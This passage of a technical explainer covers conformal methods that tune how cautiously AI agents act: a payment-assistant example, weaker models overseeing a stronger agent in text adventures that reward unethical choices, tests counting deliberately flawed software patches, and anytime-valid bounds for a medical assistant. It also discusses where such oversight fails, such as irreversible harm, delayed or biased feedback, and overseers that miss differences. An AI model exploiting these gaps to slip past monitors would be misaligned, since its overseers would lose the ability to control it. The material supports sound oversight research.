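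When a gate blocks a payment, nobody learns whether that payment would have done harm. The firm can still apply the rule if the loss counts only harmful payments that went out, because a blocked payment then has a loss of 0. But each block then loosens the gate as much as a correct payment does. A fraudster could send a hundred clumsy invoices that the gate blocks, then a better one that passes the loosened gate. A person has to review blocked payments to find out whether the gate was right to block them, or what share of harmful proposals it misses.

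Harm may also take time to appear. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026, preprint) proves that, for a similar rule, a delay of up to D decisions adds at most D/(t+1) to the bound on the average loss after t+1 decisions. If the assistant makes 50 payments a day and mistakes surface within 30 days, D is 1,500. The extra term is then 50 percentage points after 60 days (3,000 decisions) and takes about eight years to fall to one point.

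Irreversible harm is the hardest case because the rule becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. If one transfer can empty the firm's account, a stricter threshold for the next transfer does not help. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring individual actions.

### Adjusting caution instead of a prediction set

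A firm may care about the cost of decisions and have no use for prediction sets. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same feedback directly to a setting that determines how cautiously the system acts. If λ is the degree of caution and ℓ_t the loss at step t, between 0 and 1, the update is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

(Their own λ runs the other way in most of the paper, with higher values for bolder decisions.) The average loss after t steps is then at most

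α + ((λ_safe − λ_1)/η + K) / t

where λ_safe is a level of caution that makes the average loss over K steps at most α. The proof is nearly the same as before. The average loss can stay above α only if λ keeps rising, and once λ has been above λ_safe for K steps, low losses stop the rise.

One simulation tested conformal decision theory using recorded pedestrians on a university campus. A robot had to cross a junction, and λ set how much weight the robot gave to staying away from people's predicted positions. Adaptive conformal inference widens the safety region whenever predictions are poor, even for people far from the robot's path. Conformal decision theory responds only to losses from the robot's actual position. With this method, the robot crossed faster at every step size tested, but it hit people when the step size was close to zero because λ hardly changed.

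The guarantee holds only if at least one level of caution is safe. Prediction sets always meet this requirement, because a set containing every candidate always includes the correct one. For decisions in general, Lekeufack and colleagues say that a safe option may not exist and that establishing one takes domain knowledge.

Huang and colleagues state this premise precisely for a policy that adjusts its behaviour to a threshold q on its prediction errors. Such a policy is "eventually safe" if there are an error rate α_safe < α, a threshold q_safe and a number of steps K for which

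q_k ≥ q_safe for k = 1, …, K implies (1/K) · Σ 1{s(x_k, y_k) > q_k} ≤ α_safe

Here s(x_k, y_k) is the prediction error at step k, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when that error exceeds the threshold. The policy affects the inequality indirectly, because its actions determine the next x and y. For example, if a high q makes a robot slow down, the ground ahead may become easier to predict. K allows for the time the robot takes to slow down.

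Huang and colleagues tested this on a simulated motorway with a fast policy and a safe one. The car used the safe policy whenever its forecast of how close other cars would come, plus the current q, exceeded a limit. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. When they raised the top speed from the 30 metres per second used in training to 50, the fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds on average and the switching policy lasted 34.9. The switching car still crashed in some runs. The guarantee limits how often the forecast is off by more than q, but a crash can happen even when the error is within q.

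The payment assistant's most cautious setting is to ask the bookkeeper about every payment. If she wrongly approves harmful payments in 2% of cases and α is 1%, even this setting isn't safe enough. The rule would raise λ indefinitely while the harm rate stayed at 2%. K also matters if the bank processes payments overnight, because switching to a stricter setting at noon doesn't recall payments already in the queue.

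### Three uses with language models

Overman and Bayati use conformal decision theory to let weaker models restrain a stronger agent. The agent gives each possible action a a utility U(a), and several overseers also score it. One action, a₀, is a cautious fallback such as asking a person. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its overseer scores and those of the fallback:

Δ(a) = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|

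The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a) and then updates λ according to the loss. Suppose paying an invoice has a utility of 8 and a penalty of 6, while asking the bookkeeper has a utility of 5 and no penalty. At λ = 0.4, paying scores 5.6 and the assistant pays. At λ = 0.6, paying scores 4.4 and the assistant asks. The two actions score equally at λ = 0.5.

If the overseers see little difference between paying and asking, so that the penalty is only 0.1, λ must reach 30 before the assistant asks. If λ starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the bound then allows up to 301 more harmful payments than the target rate permits, compared with six when the penalty is 6. If the overseers see no difference, no value of λ can stop the payment. The theorem therefore assumes that every action other than the fallback has a positive penalty. It also assumes that the fallback never causes a loss.

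In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventures that reward unethical choices. Five overseers, all using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the ethical violations in each option, and the option with the fewest served as the fallback. The loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. These are the averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game:

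| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates are close to their targets, but the update rule produces this result almost regardless of how good the overseers are. At α = 0.05, an excess of 1.2 percentage points over 100 steps means λ ended just 0.12 above its starting value. The reward is better evidence of the overseers' quality, because poor overseers would have forced the agent into the fallback more often. With α = 0.15, the agent earned as much as without oversight while committing far fewer violations. In a separate test on software repairs, the rate of deliberately flawed patches stayed within four percentage points of each target.

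The game also provided a violation count after every step, which the payment assistant would not have. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in this feedback matter less over time if they average to zero. A persistent bias can permanently raise the average loss.

In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (AAAI 2026), Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) adjust the threshold while they train an agent, not after deployment. Their agent uses a cheap model and GPT-4o for up to four rounds. In each round, the cheap model reasons through the problem and gives an answer, which GPT-4o judges and offers to correct. A small neural network then assigns probabilities to three choices: return the cheap model's answer, return GPT-4o's answer or continue. The agent follows every choice whose probability reaches the threshold, so it can return several answers.

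During training, the cutoff loosens after a set misses the right answer and tightens after a set includes it. Si and colleagues then set the final cutoff by ordinary conformal prediction on 200 held-out questions and keep it fixed, so the guarantee for new questions again assumes exchangeability.

They report up to 30% lower cost than other methods with similar reliability. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, their agent with LLaMA-2-7B as its cheap model cost 6.6 cents for 200 questions and reached 90.2% coverage. A method with fixed uncertainty thresholds cost 9.2 cents and reached 92.3%. In the four main experiments, their agent cost 8% to 58% less than the cheapest alternative that also used conformal prediction. Coverage differs from accuracy because it also counts questions that no sequence of choices could have answered correctly. The sets on HotpotQA contained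 more than two answers on average, so someone still has to choose among them.

The workshop paper *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to agents' ratings rather than their actions. Every hour, its system computes a score for each of 50 agents from benchmark results, adoption, online sentiment and development activity. It also forecasts each score up to 72 hours ahead, with an interval that should contain the later score 80% of the time.

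After a new release of the coding agent Windsurf, the adaptive interval widened by 35% within six hours and returned to normal over 48 hours. In stable periods, adaptive intervals were 8% wider than ordinary conformal ones. The method suits this use well because the true score always becomes known a few hours or days later, whatever the interval was. A large shift can make the intervals very wide, but the long-run guarantee still holds. The proof by Gibbs and Candès doesn't require the shift to be bounded, although Gao and colleagues caution that the method does.

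### A bound that holds at every moment

Some operators need to control errors from the start, before a long-run average has settled. The preprint *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the answers released by its medical assistant to fail an automatic check. The contract applies from the first week, and the hospital keeps training the model while using it. For such cases, anytime-valid risk control provides a bound that holds, with a chosen probability, at every point in the stream simultaneously.

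Khosravi and Huo's wrapper keeps an account for each of 15 possible thresholds. Each account starts with a capital of 1 and bets that its threshold is safe, meaning that fewer than 5% of the answers it would release fail the check. For every such answer, the wrapper multiplies the capital by

1 − b · (fail − α)

where fail is 1 if the answer fails and 0 if it passes, and b is the size of the bet. With α = 0.05 and b = 0.5, a correct answer multiplies the capital by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525, so it takes 27 correct answers to make up for one failure.

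If the threshold is unsafe, the bets are fair at best, so the expected capital can't grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such an account ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This bound holds over the whole stream, so the hospital can check the accounts after each answer. With an ordinary test, repeated checks would make an unsafe threshold more likely to pass by luck.

When the wrapper tests 15 thresholds with δ = 0.05, it certifies a threshold only when that threshold's capital reaches 600. It then uses the loosest certified threshold, or releases nothing if no threshold is certified. With b = 0.5, reaching 600 takes 260 correct answers in a row. The preprint's own betting rule starts with much smaller bets and would need about 2,300. Khosravi and Huo therefore start the accounts on calibration data before deployment.

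With probability at least 1−2δ, the failure rate among released answers then stays below α plus an allowance at all times. This is the conditional rate, which conformal risk control doesn't bound. The allowance shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of released answers, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants in it. If the main constant were 1, the allowance would be over 20 percentage points after 100 answers and more than two after 10,000. The theorem alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the hospital will meet a 5% limit in the first weeks.

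The long-run methods work for any sequence of data, but this bound needs several further assumptions:

- The model and its scores must be fixed before each outcome is known, and any retraining must wait until the next round.
- At every moment, a looser threshold must have at least as high a failure rate as a stricter one. Khosravi and Huo adjust the scores on held-out data to achieve this, but later training could undo it.
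- A safe threshold must not become unsafe during the period for which its certificate is valid. Otherwise the wrapper may continue to use it.

The last assumption rules out the sudden deterioration that adaptive conformal inference can handle. A variant of the wrapper resets all accounts at scheduled times and then needs roughly 100 to 400 rounds to certify a threshold again. Even then, the safe limit may tighten by no more than one grid step between resets.

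The wrapper also runs the check on answers it withholds. Otherwise, the accounts for looser thresholds would receive no new evidence, and the wrapper could never loosen its threshold. A program can check a withheld medical answer as easily as a released one, but it is much harder to find out whether a blocked payment would have gone to a fraudster.

Khosravi and Huo tested the wrapper on eight sets of questions from medicine, finance, law, science and mathematics, and counted a violation whenever the observed failure rate exceeded α. The wrapper had no violations in 480 streams. On one set of medical exam questions, where α was 20%, 31.5% of all the model's answers failed. The wrapper released 39.4% of the answers, and 11.4% of those released failed. Adaptive conformal inference violated the limit in every stream at the main settings, but the test suits it poorly because it steers an average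 towards α from both sides, so that average will often be slightly above α.

In five more experiments, the models kept training between rounds. The wrapper again had no violations and released at least half of the answers, but the limits were 15% to 40%, far above the hospital's 5%. The researchers also lengthened these streams by repeating the recorded rounds in shuffled order, which mixes early and late versions of the model and hides some of the drift.

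The hardest tests used 16 adversarial orderings of the questions. The wrapper again had no violations, but it released no answers in nine of the 16, although the preprint says that it never refused completely in any test. Its average failure rate of 3.2% counts those nine tests as zero. In the seven tests where it released answers, the average was about 7%.
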